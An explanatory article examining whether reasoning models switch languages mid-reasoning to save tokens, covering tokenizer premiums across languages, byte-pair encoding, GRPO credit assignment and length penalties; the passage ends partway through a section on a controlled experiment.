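# Do reasoning models switch languages to save tokens?

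## What does it mean for a model to switch language mid-reasoning, and why was token cost suspected?

Reasoning models are large language models that write out a worked solution before they give an answer. Occasionally the language changes partway through. For example, a solution that starts in English might switch to Chinese for a sentence or a paragraph and then return to English. Reports of this multiplied in January 2025, and some people suggested that models switched to save tokens, the units of text in which they write. Some writing systems may express the same content in fewer tokens, so a model under pressure to be brief might start to use them.

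### Tokens, traces and training

Language models read and write text in tokens, each of which can be a word, part of a word, a single character or even part of a character. A fixed procedure called a tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary before the text reaches the model, and turns the model's output back into text. Developers build the vocabulary from a large sample of text, usually by giving the most frequent strings their own tokens, so a common English word takes one token and a rare word takes several. In a script that was scarce in the sample, one character can take two or three. The number of tokens in a sentence therefore depends on its language and on the tokenizer, and the same Chinese sentence can take more tokens in one model than in another.

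Cost is also measured in tokens, because a model produces them one at a time and each requires another pass of computation. Reasoning models produce many tokens, including those in the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which they write before the final answer. In its April 2026 documentation for GPT-5.5, OpenAI describes the trace as a long internal chain of thought and says that its reasoning models learn to produce one through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes highly rewarded outputs more probable.

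Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers can be checked automatically, such as maths problems with known solutions. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and a program rewards each attempt according to whether its final answer is correct. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the successful attempts and lowers it for those in the failed ones.

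*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that shows the method in a nearly pure form. The Chinese company DeepSeek built it from a base model trained on a large body of text, and gave it no human-written examples of reasoning to imitate. R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts at each question, and an algorithm named GRPO scored each attempt against the others. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to format, chiefly putting the reasoning between designated tags. It did not depend on language, so a trace in English, Chinese or a mixture of the two earned the same reward as long as the answer was right and the tags were in place.

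### What counts as a switch

Language switching here means changing language within a reasoning trace, or changing from the prompt's language to another. A trace that contains such a change is a mixed trace. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) opens with an example in which a model working on a counting problem in English writes one sentence in Chinese, then continues in English. The Chinese sentence sets out the next step, which is to find how many numbers from 1 to 100 are multiples of 60, and it could have been written in English.

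Linguists call it code-switching when bilingual speakers switch languages, and some researchers use the term for models too. Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, point out that reasoning models code-switch even though developers often train them to write in a single language. They note that some earlier researchers regarded the behaviour as an error, while others tried to control it through the wording of the prompt or through decoding, the step that picks each next token from the probabilities the model assigns.

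A trace can contain foreign words without making this kind of switch. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) examined how s1, a reasoning model fine-tuned on English data, handled questions in four languages. At least 92.5% of the sentences in its traces were purely English. Most of the mixing in the rest followed a pattern the paper calls "quote-and-think", in which the model copies a phrase from the question in its original language and then reasons about it in English. A copied phrase is poor evidence that the model is saving tokens, since it is only repeating the user's words. Questions in Russian produced the most mixing of whole sentences, with the trace going from English into Russian and back, which is much closer to the multiples-of-60 example.

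A model can also reason in a different language from the prompt's right from the start. Qi, Chen and colleagues, in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, tested two leading families of reasoning models on questions in a range of languages and found that even the most advanced models often reverted to English. Such cases do little to show whether models switch languages to save tokens. English is usually the most common language in a model's training data, and where it also dominated the text used to build the tokenizer, it will need relatively few tokens, so both the training data and token savings would predict a switch to English. Switches away from English are harder to explain, and one of these drew the public's attention.

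### The reports

On 5 January 2025, an X user named Nero asked why o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was thinking in Chinese, according to Gizmodo's *Why Does ChatGPT's Algorithm 'Think' in Chinese?*. Four days later another user, Rishab Jain, posted a similar question about o1 pro and added that no part of the conversation, which was more than five messages long, had been in Chinese. TechSpot gathered further accounts in which o1 began reasoning in English, switched to Chinese, Persian or another language, and gave its final answer in English, on tasks from simple counting to complex problems. Press coverage that month also mentioned Hindi and Thai. OpenAI had no immediate explanation when Gizmodo asked for one.

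These posts are weak evidence because they are anecdotes, and nobody can work out from them how often o1 switched. The users also weren't seeing o1's raw chain of thought. OpenAI had decided to hide it and display a model-generated summary instead, according to a passage reproduced in LifeArchitect.ai's *o1* (2024). The same page quotes an OpenAI question-and-answer session for developers, which warned that the summary was not guaranteed to be faithful to the actual reasoning. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, likewise described a separate mechanism that turned the steps into something more readable. So a Chinese sentence on a user's screen may have come from a raw trace that was partly in Chinese, or the summarising may have introduced it. The user could not count the tokens o1 had used in either case.

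DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero, from the same month, is more reliable because DeepSeek could read the model's full traces. The abstract of the first version of *DeepSeek-R1* lists language mixing and poor readability as problems with R1-Zero. The revised text adds that the model occasionally combined English and Chinese within a single response. DeepSeek considered this a defect and added a reward for keeping to one language when it trained the successor model, R1.

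Later models also produced mixed text. On 22 September 2025, DeepSeek (2025) announced an update, V3.1-Terminus, and listed "fewer CN/EN mix-ups" as its first improvement. The model card lists mixed Chinese-English text among the issues that users had reported. DeepSeek did not say in either document whether the mixing occurred in reasoning traces or in final answers, so the episode is only weak evidence about reasoning.

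OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a coding model released in February, includes findings from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with access to the model's reasoning. Apollo found that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. Zvi Mowshowitz also quotes these figures in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. The rate for GPT-5.3-Codex is only about one token in 180, but it is more than thirty times the rate for GPT-5. Counting by script also misses switches into languages with a Latin alphabet, such as Spanish or Vietnamese.

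Apollo also observed that these words often made sense as substitutes for English words within an otherwise English passage, which is at least compatible with a search for shorter expressions. It found them more often where the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops. That fits badly with the idea of saving tokens, since a model stuck in a loop wastes far more tokens than any choice of script could save.

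### The proposed causes

Rohan Paul, an AI engineer whom Gizmodo quoted, suggested that o1 might switch languages because some offer "tokenization efficiencies or easier mappings for specific problem types". These are two different hypotheses. The first is that the same reasoning step takes fewer tokens in Chinese. The second is that the model is more likely to get the step right in Chinese, however many tokens it takes. Another commentator, Raj Mehta, proposed only the second. Mehta suggested that o1 handles concepts in an abstract form that belongs to no language, and may then "reason" in whichever language maps most efficiently to the problem, which need not be the one that uses the fewest tokens.

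Tiezhen Wang, a bilingual software engineer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets, prefers to do mathematics in Chinese because "each digit is just one syllable", which makes calculation crisp. This is plausible for human arithmetic but probably doesn't apply to models, because they generate text in tokens rather than spoken syllables. The numeral 7 is the same character in English and Chinese text, however it is pronounced. Chinese might still save tokens in the words around the numbers, but checking that would require counting tokens rather than syllables.

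Several people suggested training data as the cause instead, as Jain had in the original post. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wondered whether the makers of closed models were using open datasets, a field that Delangue said Chinese developers dominated. Ted Xiao, a researcher at Google DeepMind, proposed a more specific mechanism. AI companies buy expert-level reasoning data in science, mathematics and coding from outside labelling firms, many of which are in China because of cost and the supply of experts. This would explain why Chinese appeared in the middle of hard problems, which are the kind companies buy such data for, but it wouldn't explain why Persian appeared.

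*DeepSeek-R1* attributes R1-Zero's language mixing to the base model's training on text in several languages, mainly English and Chinese. While training R1, DeepSeek also observed that mixing was particularly common when the training prompts were in more than one language. DeepSeek knows what went into its models, so its explanation carries more weight than outsiders' guesses about o1, although the paper spends only half a sentence on the cause.

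Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, questioned how people were describing the behaviour. He told TechCrunch, in remarks that TechSpot repeated, that a model does not know what a language is: "It's all just text to it." On this view, the model does not decide to leave English. It has learned which strings tend to follow which, and if Chinese text tended to follow a certain kind of step in training, it may do so again. Wang described a similar association in people, giving the example of switching to English for topics such as unconscious bias after first meeting the ideas in that language. Learned association is largely compatible with the training-data explanation, since it describes how the data would have its effect.

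Guzdial's point does not rule out token cost either. Training could lead a model to switch languages by favouring shorter strings of tokens, if some of those strings were in Chinese. The model would not need to know that Chinese uses fewer tokens or choose it for that reason.

Luca Soldaini, a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI, told TechCrunch that deployed models are too opaque for anyone to substantiate this kind of observation about them. His objection applies equally to every proposed cause, including Paul's and Xiao's, because outsiders had no access to o1's raw traces, training data or reward. The objection is much weaker for models whose developers publish the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), since anyone with the hardware can run such a model, keep the whole trace and count the switches. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*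 (2025) did this with QwQ-32B-Preview. Most of the usable evidence on token cost therefore comes from open models, and any conclusion about o1 has to be an extrapolation.

### The token-cost claim as a chain

In Paul's wording the token-cost idea is too loose to test. Stated more exactly, it is a chain of three claims:

1. Under the model's own tokenizer, some other script expresses the same idea in fewer tokens than the script in which the trace is running.
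2. Something in training or in decoding rewards that saving, so that the shorter version becomes more probable.
3. The switches go where the saving is: into the cheaper script, and at the points where it is cheaper.

Suppose one step of a proof takes 20 tokens in English and 15 in Chinese. The first claim then holds for that step. The second claim holds only if the five-token saving affects the reward or how the system picks its next token. Otherwise, the saving has no influence on what the model writes. The third claim holds only if Chinese appears more often at steps like this one than at steps where it would take at least as many tokens as English.

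Researchers can test each link separately. To test whether one language needs fewer tokens than another, they need only a tokenizer and a set of texts with good translations. The content has to be the same in both languages, since a Chinese trace may also be short because it contains less reasoning. To test whether training for shorter traces encourages switching, they can read the reward function if the developer has published it, or train two copies of a model, one with a length penalty and one without, and see whether the first switches more. To test whether actual switches save tokens, they can take each second-language passage from real mixed traces, translate it back into the first language, and count the tokens in both versions.

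Token cost can explain a switch only if all three links hold, and even then another cause might produce the same switch. Chinese may take fewer tokens than English and also be plentiful in the training data, in which case either could explain a switch from English to Chinese. A switch from English to Persian, Hindi or Thai is more informative. If those scripts take more tokens than English for the same content, saving tokens would not explain the switch.

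## Does Chinese, or any other script, need fewer tokens than English?

Chinese and other scripts usually don't need fewer tokens than English. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) counted the tokens that seven widely used tokenizers need for the same news articles in English and Chinese. Chinese took 5% fewer tokens than English under DeepSeek's tokenizer and between 3% and 40% more under the other six. So the first claim in the token-cost chain, that some other script expresses the same idea in fewer tokens, holds on average for Chinese in DeepSeek's models but not in most others. The results differ because developers build their tokenizers differently.

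### Byte-pair encoding

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which Gage published in 1994 as a method of data compression. A computer stores text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. In UTF-8, the standard scheme for turning characters into bytes, an English letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic or Arabic letter takes two, and a Chinese, Thai or Hindi character takes three. The English word "cat" and the Chinese character for cat, 猫, are therefore both three bytes long.

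The starting vocabulary contains only the 256 possible bytes, so at this stage both cost three tokens. The algorithm then enlarges the vocabulary:

1. Split a large sample of text into single bytes.
2. Count how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs.
3. Join the most frequent pair into a new token, add it to the vocabulary, and replace the pair with it throughout the sample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the vocabulary reaches the planned size, which for current models is usually between 100,000 and 260,000 tokens.

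*Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) illustrates the procedure with "she shakes shoes", which has 16 characters including the spaces. The most frequent pair is s and h, which occurs three times, so merging it into "sh" leaves 13 tokens. The next merge joins the space to the "sh" after it, and the one after that joins e and s. Each of these pairs occurs twice, so the two merges leave nine tokens. The procedure then stops because no pair occurs more than once.

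The list of merges then stays fixed. To encode new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the merges in the order it learned them. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a list with two merges, b + a and then ba + b. The first turns "babab" into ba, ba, b, and the second turns those into ba, bab. The tokenizer doesn't merge a pair that is missing from the list, however often it occurs in the new text.

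The number of tokens 猫 takes depends on this list. If the character was rare in the sample, its bytes never merge and it takes three tokens. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *Mythbuster* that this can happen under some tokenizers. If it was common, the three bytes become one token. If it often followed 熊 (bear), the two characters may merge again into a single six-byte token for 熊猫 (panda). Older vocabularies had little room for such merges. By Churchill and Skiena's count, GPT-2's vocabulary covered only 195 three-byte characters across all scripts, while GPT-4o's covers 4,561.

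Most tokenizers also split text at spaces before they merge anything, so no token can span two words, and "of the" takes at least two tokens. Chinese puts no spaces between words, so a frequent Chinese phrase can become one token. Foroutan and colleagues point out that languages without spaces may compress further for this reason. But developers can allow merges across spaces. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) presents a tokenizer that does this with the same vocabulary size as GPT-4o's. This tokenizer needs 6% fewer tokens than GPT-4o's for English and 11% more for Chinese, although the Chinese figure also reflects a small Chinese sample and a three-character cap on the chunks it could merge.

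### Why the training sample matters

BPE picks whichever merge saves the most tokens across the sample, so the languages that fill the sample get most of the vocabulary. Serval tested this with tokenizers of 50,000 tokens, each trained on 48 million bytes of European Parliament proceedings, and varied only the share of French. With no French in the sample, French text needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as its English translation. With 25% French, it needed 1.17 times as many. Raising the share from 25% to 75% reduced the French token count by only another 2.3% and increased the English count by 3.8%. At the highest share of French, French needed about a quarter fewer tokens than English, because the English count had risen. English needs few tokens under commercial tokenizers largely because their developers train them on so much of it.

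The same paper incidentally shows how many tokens Chinese needs when a tokenizer is built without it. Serval built a prototype tokenizer for French from a sample of French, English and Python code. On the news articles, it needs 155,652 tokens for Chinese and 51,452 for English, a ratio of about three. Tekken, the tokenizer of the French company Mistral, has the same vocabulary size of 131,072 tokens, but its sample evidently included Chinese, and it needs only 1.4 times as many tokens for Chinese as for English.

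Meta based Llama 3's vocabulary on the one OpenAI used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but made it about 27,000 tokens larger. In Churchill and Skiena's measurements, Chinese fell from 1.89 times the English token count to 1.30 with the larger vocabulary, and Hindi fell from 4.83 to 2.56. Hebrew stayed at about 3.7 and Telugu at 8.44, presumably because few of the extra tokens were in their scripts.

Vocabulary size alone predicts little about how many tokens a text needs. In *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, Ovcharov (2026) split Ukrainian legal terms with six tokenizers. Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3 both have vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens, but Llama's tokenizer splits the Ukrainian word for "responsibility" into four tokens and DeepSeek's splits it into eight. The tokenizer for Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a vocabulary of about 151,000 tokens and splits the word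 into nine. Ovcharov attributes the higher counts to Qwen and DeepSeek having trained mainly on English and Chinese text and given few vocabulary entries to pieces of Ukrainian words.

When a tokenizer's vocabulary has a fixed size, giving more of it to one language leaves less for others. When Arimbur and colleagues tripled the samples of 44 languages on which their tokenizer still trailed GPT-4o's, it overtook GPT-4o's on 33 more languages. But it lost its lead on eight others, including Korean and Greek, and needed slightly more tokens for English. A developer who wants Chinese to use fewer tokens faces the same tradeoff, which is consistent with DeepSeek's high token counts for Ukrainian and Hindi.

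### Measuring the cost of an idea

Two quantities describe how expensive a language is. Fertility is the average number of tokens that a tokenizer $T$ spends per word of language $\ell$:

$$F_T(\ell)=\frac{\text{tokens in the text}}{\text{words in the text}}$$

The token premium compares translations of the same content:

$$P_T(\ell)=\frac{N_T(\ell)}{N_T(\mathrm{en})}$$

Here $N_T(\mathrm{en})$ is the total number of tokens in a set of English sentences, and $N_T(\ell)$ is the total in their translations. A premium of 1.26 means the translations take 26% more tokens than the English, and a premium below 1 means they take fewer.

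Only the premium measures cost per idea. Fertility leaves out how many words a language uses to express the idea, which the following identity makes explicit, with $W$ standing for the number of words in each version:

$$P_T(\ell)=\frac{F_T(\ell)}{F_T(\mathrm{en})}\times\frac{W_{\ell}}{W_{\mathrm{en}}}$$

For Chinese, the number of words matters enough to reverse the answer. *Beyond Fertility* (Nayeem, Alqahtani and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.82 to 2.40 tokens per word for Chinese and 1.22 to 1.27 for English, across six tokenizers on news and informal text. On news text, DeepSeek-V3's tokenizer used 1.95 tokens per Chinese word and 1.23 per English word, a difference of 59%. But on Serval's translated articles, the same tokenizer needs 5% fewer tokens for Chinese than for English. These results can both be right if the Chinese version has about six words for every ten in English. The word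 count depends partly on convention, because written Chinese does not mark where words end.

The highest of these fertility figures, 2.40 for Qwen2.5, is harder to reconcile with the premiums. GPT-4o's tokenizer scored about 1.9. A Chinese text has the same number of words whichever tokenizer is used, so Qwen2.5 should also have a higher premium than GPT-4o. Serval found the opposite for the closely related Qwen3 tokenizer, which had a premium of 1.03 against GPT-4o's 1.26. Nayeem and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 keep the largest share of common Chinese words whole, which fits Serval's result better than their own fertility figure does.

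Other shortcuts also mislead. *The African Language Tax* (2026) defines its premium as a ratio of fertilities (tokens per word). By that definition, French has a premium of 1.18 over English under GPT-4o's tokenizer, whereas Serval's count on translations gives 1.36, probably in large part because the French version contains more words. Counting bytes per token is worse. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026), a comparison of seven tokenizers across 100 languages, found that Google's Gemma 3 tokenizer fits 9.3 bytes of Hindi into each token. For English, most current tokenizers fit 4.2 to 4.8 characters, and so about as many bytes, into each token, according to *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark. Hindi therefore looks twice as efficient as English, yet its premium under Gemma 3 is 1.34. Its byte count is high because each Hindi character takes three bytes. Gubler warns against using these figures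 to compare languages.

Parallel text avoids these problems. FLORES-200 is a set of sentences professionally translated into about 200 languages, and researchers usually count tokens on about 1,000 or 2,000 of those sentences. NTREX-128, the corpus behind Serval's figures, contains 1,997 English news sentences and 128 reference translations of each. In *TokEval*, Meister (2026) recommends counting tokens per line of such a corpus, because every language has the same number of lines.

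These corpora are an imperfect guide to reasoning traces because they contain edited prose, and a model working through a proof writes differently. The NTREX translators also started from English, and a translation may be wordier than a text composed in Chinese. If so, the premiums somewhat overstate how many tokens a model needs to write its own sentences in Chinese.

### The break-even point for Chinese

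Many people argue that Chinese needs fewer tokens because each character carries a lot of meaning. Ren and colleagues trace a popular version of this claim to a short YouTube video with more than 2.6 million views, which put the saving at 40% and cited no research. Counting characters can show what the argument depends on.

Ren and colleagues quote an informal test of GPT-4o's tokenizer that found about 4.75 characters per token in English and 1.33 in Chinese. Suppose a passage has $E$ characters in English and $C$ in Chinese. The English version costs $E/4.75$ tokens and the Chinese version $C/1.33$, so Chinese is cheaper only when

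$$\frac{E}{C} > \frac{4.75}{1.33} \approx 3.57$$

At this rate, an English sentence of 100 characters takes about 21 tokens. The Chinese version would use fewer tokens only if it had fewer than 28 characters.

Real translations fall short of that. Under GPT-4o's tokenizer the Chinese premium on Serval's news articles is 1.26, so the English articles have roughly 2.8 times as many characters as the Chinese ones (3.57 divided by 1.26). This is an estimate, since the rates of 4.75 and 1.33 come from other text. At that ratio, the 100-character sentence becomes about 35 Chinese characters and takes 26 or 27 tokens. Chinese is much denser per character, but GPT-4o's tokenizer uses enough extra tokens per character to outweigh the difference.

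The threshold is lower for DeepSeek. If the same articles have a character ratio of 2.8 and a premium of 0.95, the break-even ratio is 0.95 × 2.8, or about 2.7, so the average article is only just above it. A passage whose English version is 2.5 times as long as the Chinese would take about 8% more tokens in Chinese, even in a DeepSeek model.

Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a vocabulary with many Chinese tokens. Gubler found that its tokenizer uses 0.67 tokens per Chinese character, or about 1.5 characters per token. If its English falls in the usual range of 4.2 to 4.8 characters per token, the break-even ratio is between 2.8 and 3.2. By this estimate, a Kimi model would need about as many tokens for Chinese as for English, or slightly more.

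Token counts also vary a good deal between sentences. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) mentions a short everyday sentence in Marathi, an Indian language, that takes only six tokens under GPT-4o's tokenizer, although Marathi overall needs 82% more tokens than English under the same tokenizer. Likewise, a Chinese phrase can take fewer tokens than its English equivalent in a model that needs more tokens for Chinese overall, so a higher average doesn't rule out that particular switches save tokens.

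### Premiums by language and tokenizer

Differences in token counts between languages first drew wide attention in 2023. Petrov and colleagues, in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, found that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Serval credits them with the term "tokenization premium" and with showing that even closely related European languages could need about 50% more tokens than English. Ahia and colleagues, in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, showed that speakers of many languages pay more for the same service, because AI companies bill by the token, and also tend to get worse results.

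Some languages still need many times more tokens than English. Arimbur and colleagues found that Santali, written in its own script, Ol Chiki, needs 13.7 times as many under GPT-4o's tokenizer. The ratio for Chinese has fallen much more. On FLORES-200, Churchill and Skiena found that Chinese needs 3.19 times as many tokens as English under the tokenizer of GPT-2 and GPT-3, 1.89 times as many under that of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 1.26 times as many under GPT-4o's. Traditional characters need more tokens than simplified ones, with a ratio to English of 1.42 under GPT-4o's tokenizer.

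The table gives token counts relative to English under four current tokenizers. The last column is for o200k, which OpenAI has used since GPT-4o.

| Language (script) | Qwen | DeepSeek V3/V4 | Llama 3 | GPT (o200k) | Source and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (simplified Han) | 1.03 | 0.95 | 1.31 | 1.26 | Serval, NTREX-128 |
| French (Latin) | 1.56 | 1.55 | 1.58 | 1.36 | Serval, NTREX-128 |
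| Arabic (Arabic) | 1.66 | 1.70 | 1.73 | 1.43 | Serval, NTREX-128 |
| Hindi (Devanagari) | 4.56 | 2.90 | 2.63 | 1.61 | Serval, NTREX-128 |
| Urdu (Arabic) | 3.16 | 2.37 | 3.13 | 1.66 | Arimbur and colleagues; Llama 3 from Churchill and Skiena; FLORES-200 |
| Ukrainian (Cyrillic) | about 2.9 | about 2.5 | about 1.9 | about 2.0 | Ovcharov, per word on parallel text |

The Qwen column shows figures for Qwen3, except for Urdu, which uses Qwen2.5. The Ukrainian figures are ratios of tokens per word, taking 1.23 for English, so they are not true premiums. Ukrainian has no articles and probably needs fewer words than English for the same content, which would make the true premiums somewhat lower. But even with Llama 3's tokenizer, Ukrainian would match English's token count only if it used about half as many words.

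Independent measurements agree closely with Serval's. Arimbur and colleagues measured Hindi premiums on FLORES-200 of 4.43 for Qwen2.5, 2.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and 1.57 for o200k, all within about 3% of Serval's figures. Churchill and Skiena's Chinese premiums for Llama 3 and GPT-4o match Serval's to within 0.01. Serval's margins of error for Chinese, which cover only news prose, never exceed 2.3 percentage points, so DeepSeek's 5% saving on such text is real but small.

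A premium doesn't show which model uses the fewest tokens overall, because each tokenizer has its own English baseline. Anthropic's current tokenizer, for example, has a Chinese premium of 1.15, but it needs about 84,000 tokens for the English articles, while the others need 52,000 to 54,000. Each tokenizer's own baseline is the right one for studying language switching, because a model can write only with its own tokenizer and can save only the difference between Chinese and English under it.

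The difference in token counts between Chinese and English therefore varies among the models in the early reports. OpenAI released o1 after GPT-4o, so o1 presumably used o200k, which needs about a quarter more tokens for Chinese prose than for English on average. DeepSeek built R1-Zero on DeepSeek-V3, whose tokenizer needs about 5% fewer tokens for Chinese. QwQ-32B-Preview belongs to the Qwen2.5 generation, for which Chinese and English probably need about the same number of tokens.

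DeepSeek's figure still applies to its newest models. Arimbur and colleagues compared the published files and found that three V4-generation models use the same vocabulary and merges as V3, with different special tokens. Qwen's figure may be out of date for its latest models, because *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) lists a separate, larger tokenizer for Qwen3.6.

The early reports also mentioned Persian, Hindi and Thai. Hindi needs more tokens than English under all four tokenizers, and more than four times as many under Qwen's. Persian uses an extended Arabic alphabet, as Urdu does, and both Arabic and Urdu need at least 43% more tokens than English under every tokenizer in the table. Persian would have to compress far better than either to save tokens. Gubler's lowest figure for Thai is 0.37 tokens per character under Gemma 3, or 2.7 characters per token. Thai would then need fewer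 tokens than English only if the English version had at least one and a half times as many characters. That seems unlikely, because Thai spells out sounds much as English does.

The script also accounts for much of Hindi's token count. Many people type Hindi in Latin letters, and Arimbur and colleagues compared the same sentences in Latin letters and in Devanagari. The Latin version needs only 43% as many tokens as the Devanagari under Qwen2.5's tokenizer, and 68% as many under DeepSeek-V3's. A Qwen model that used Hindi to save tokens should therefore write it in Latin letters, but even then it would probably save nothing compared with English. Social media posts that mix Hindi and English in Latin letters needed 28% to 36% more tokens than their English translations under the GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen tokenizers, partly because the posts contained 8% more words.

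### Code and mathematical notation

Equations, numerals, variable names and code cost about the same whichever language surrounds them, so switching can save tokens only on the prose. If a share $m$ of an English trace's tokens is notation or code, the cost of the whole trace after a switch, relative to English, is

$$m + (1-m)\,P$$

With DeepSeek's Chinese premium of 0.95, a trace that is half notation would have 0.975 times as many tokens if all of its prose were in Chinese instead of English and its content stayed the same. A trace of 10,000 tokens would shrink by 250. Under o200k, it would grow by 13%.

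Tokenizers that favour Chinese seem to handle code about as efficiently as other tokenizers do. Gubler found that the tokenizers of Llama 3.1, Kimi K2 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss fit almost the same number of bytes of code into each token, though they handle human languages very differently. This is probably because developers train them on overlapping collections of code and because programming languages use a small set of characters.

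Ren and colleagues tested the popular claim on real coding work. They gave three models 50 software bugs to fix, once with the task description in English and once in Chinese, and added up the prompt tokens over each run. With Chinese descriptions, MiniMax-2.7 used 1.28 times as many prompt tokens as with English ones, GPT-5.4-mini 1.09 times as many and GLM-5 0.98 times as many. None came close to a 40% saving. These ratios do not measure the tokenizer's effect alone, because a model that takes more steps to fix a bug also uses more prompt tokens. API errors also left only 39 to 49 usable tasks in Chinese, compared with 50 in English.

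Total cost can also mislead in the other direction. *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on dialogue games in 30 languages. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's full set of games cost $2.67 in English and $0.59 in Chinese. The Chinese set was 5% smaller because it left out a word game that needs five-letter words, and DeepSeek's tokenizer would save only about another 5%. Most of the difference must therefore come from how much text the model read and wrote in each language, and some of it may come from games the model broke off early.

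## What in training could reward a model for using cheaper tokens?

The most direct way to reward a model for using fewer tokens is a length penalty, which lowers the reward for longer outputs. A reward for correctness alone does not directly favour brevity, and DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero, whose language mixing is well documented, only for correctness and format. Training can still favour short traces indirectly, for example by cutting off answers that exceed a maximum length.

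### How GRPO assigns credit

GRPO, the algorithm behind R1-Zero, samples a group of $G$ answers to the same question and scores each against the others. *DeepSeek-R1* defines the advantage of answer $i$ as

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the advantage is positive, training raises the probability of the tokens in that answer, and if it is negative, training lowers it. All the tokens in an answer share one advantage. A Chinese sentence in a successful English trace therefore gets the same credit as the sentences around it, whether or not it helped.

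Suppose a model answers a question four times, using 600, 900, 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, and all four answers are correct. If a correct answer earns 1, the mean reward is also 1, so every advantage is zero and the shortest answer is favored no more than the longest. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator.) If one of the four were wrong and earned 0, its advantage would be −1.73 and each correct answer's would be 0.58, regardless of length.

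Groups with identical rewards become more common as a model improves. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulated training on 6,000 prompts and found that the share of such groups rose towards one as more prompts had only correct answers. Under a correctness-only reward, those prompts stop contributing to training. Such a reward could still favour a language whose traces are correct more often, but it would do so because of accuracy, regardless of how many tokens the traces used.

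### Adding a length penalty

Now suppose the reward for a correct answer is 1 − 0.0001 × tokens. Two answers of 900 tokens score 0.91 and two of 1,000 tokens score 0.90. The mean is 0.905 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are

$$\frac{0.91-0.905}{0.005}=+1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.90-0.905}{0.005}=-1$$

Without a length penalty, a group of two correct and two wrong answers would get exactly these advantages. So in this group, being 10% shorter raises an answer's advantage as much as being correct would. Making the penalty ten times weaker wouldn't change the advantages, because the division cancels out the penalty's size. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) left the division out of their length-penalty experiment for this reason.

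If the 900-token answers were shorter only because part of their prose was in a script that needs fewer tokens, training would make those passages more likely and the longer English wording less likely. The model would then switch languages slightly more often on similar questions. But GRPO can only reinforce what the model has sampled, so the model must already switch occasionally for this to start.

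The effect is much weaker when the group includes a wrong answer, so length matters most on questions the model already answers correctly nearly every time. With rewards of 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0, the three correct answers get advantages of 0.59, 0.57 and 0.57, so the shortest is only slightly ahead.

Answers also differ in length for many reasons besides script. Writing the prose in Chinese saves only about 2.5% of the tokens in a trace that is half notation under DeepSeek's tokenizer, or 250 tokens in 10,000. If the lengths in the group had a standard deviation of 2,000 tokens, that saving would add only about 0.125 to the advantage. This effect, if consistent, could add up over thousands of groups, but a false start or a redundant check would usually affect the score far more.

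Developers have tried many forms of length penalty. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes one that always ranks shorter correct answers above longer ones, and others that penalize long answers less or adjust their strength to the model's accuracy. *DRPO* (2025) reports that adding a length penalty to GRPO can cause training to discourage correct answers. In one example, a correct answer's advantage falls from 1 to −0.17. A correct trace in a script that requires more tokens could become less likely in the same way.

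Many developers also reward a model for keeping to one language, which discourages switching. In preliminary experiments for *Magistral* (2025), a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, models trained without language constraints often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. The final recipe added 0.1 to the reward when the problem, the reasoning and the answer were all in the same language. At the penalty rate in the example above, a switch would have to save 1,000 tokens to offset the lost bonus.

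R1's language reward is the proportion of words in the trace that are in the target language, so moving a tenth of the words into another language lowers the reward by 0.1. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a stricter rule, giving mixed-language outputs the lowest reward in the batch. If a model trained with such a reward rarely switches, that is weak evidence against the idea that models switch languages to save tokens, because the reward may have suppressed the switching.

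### A controlled test within English

Clark and colleagues ran what is probably the closest controlled test of whether a length penalty changes how a model words the same content. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Most events had two correct wordings that differed by one token, such as "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong". The reward was 1 for a correct, well-formed sentence, minus a penalty $\lambda$ for each token.

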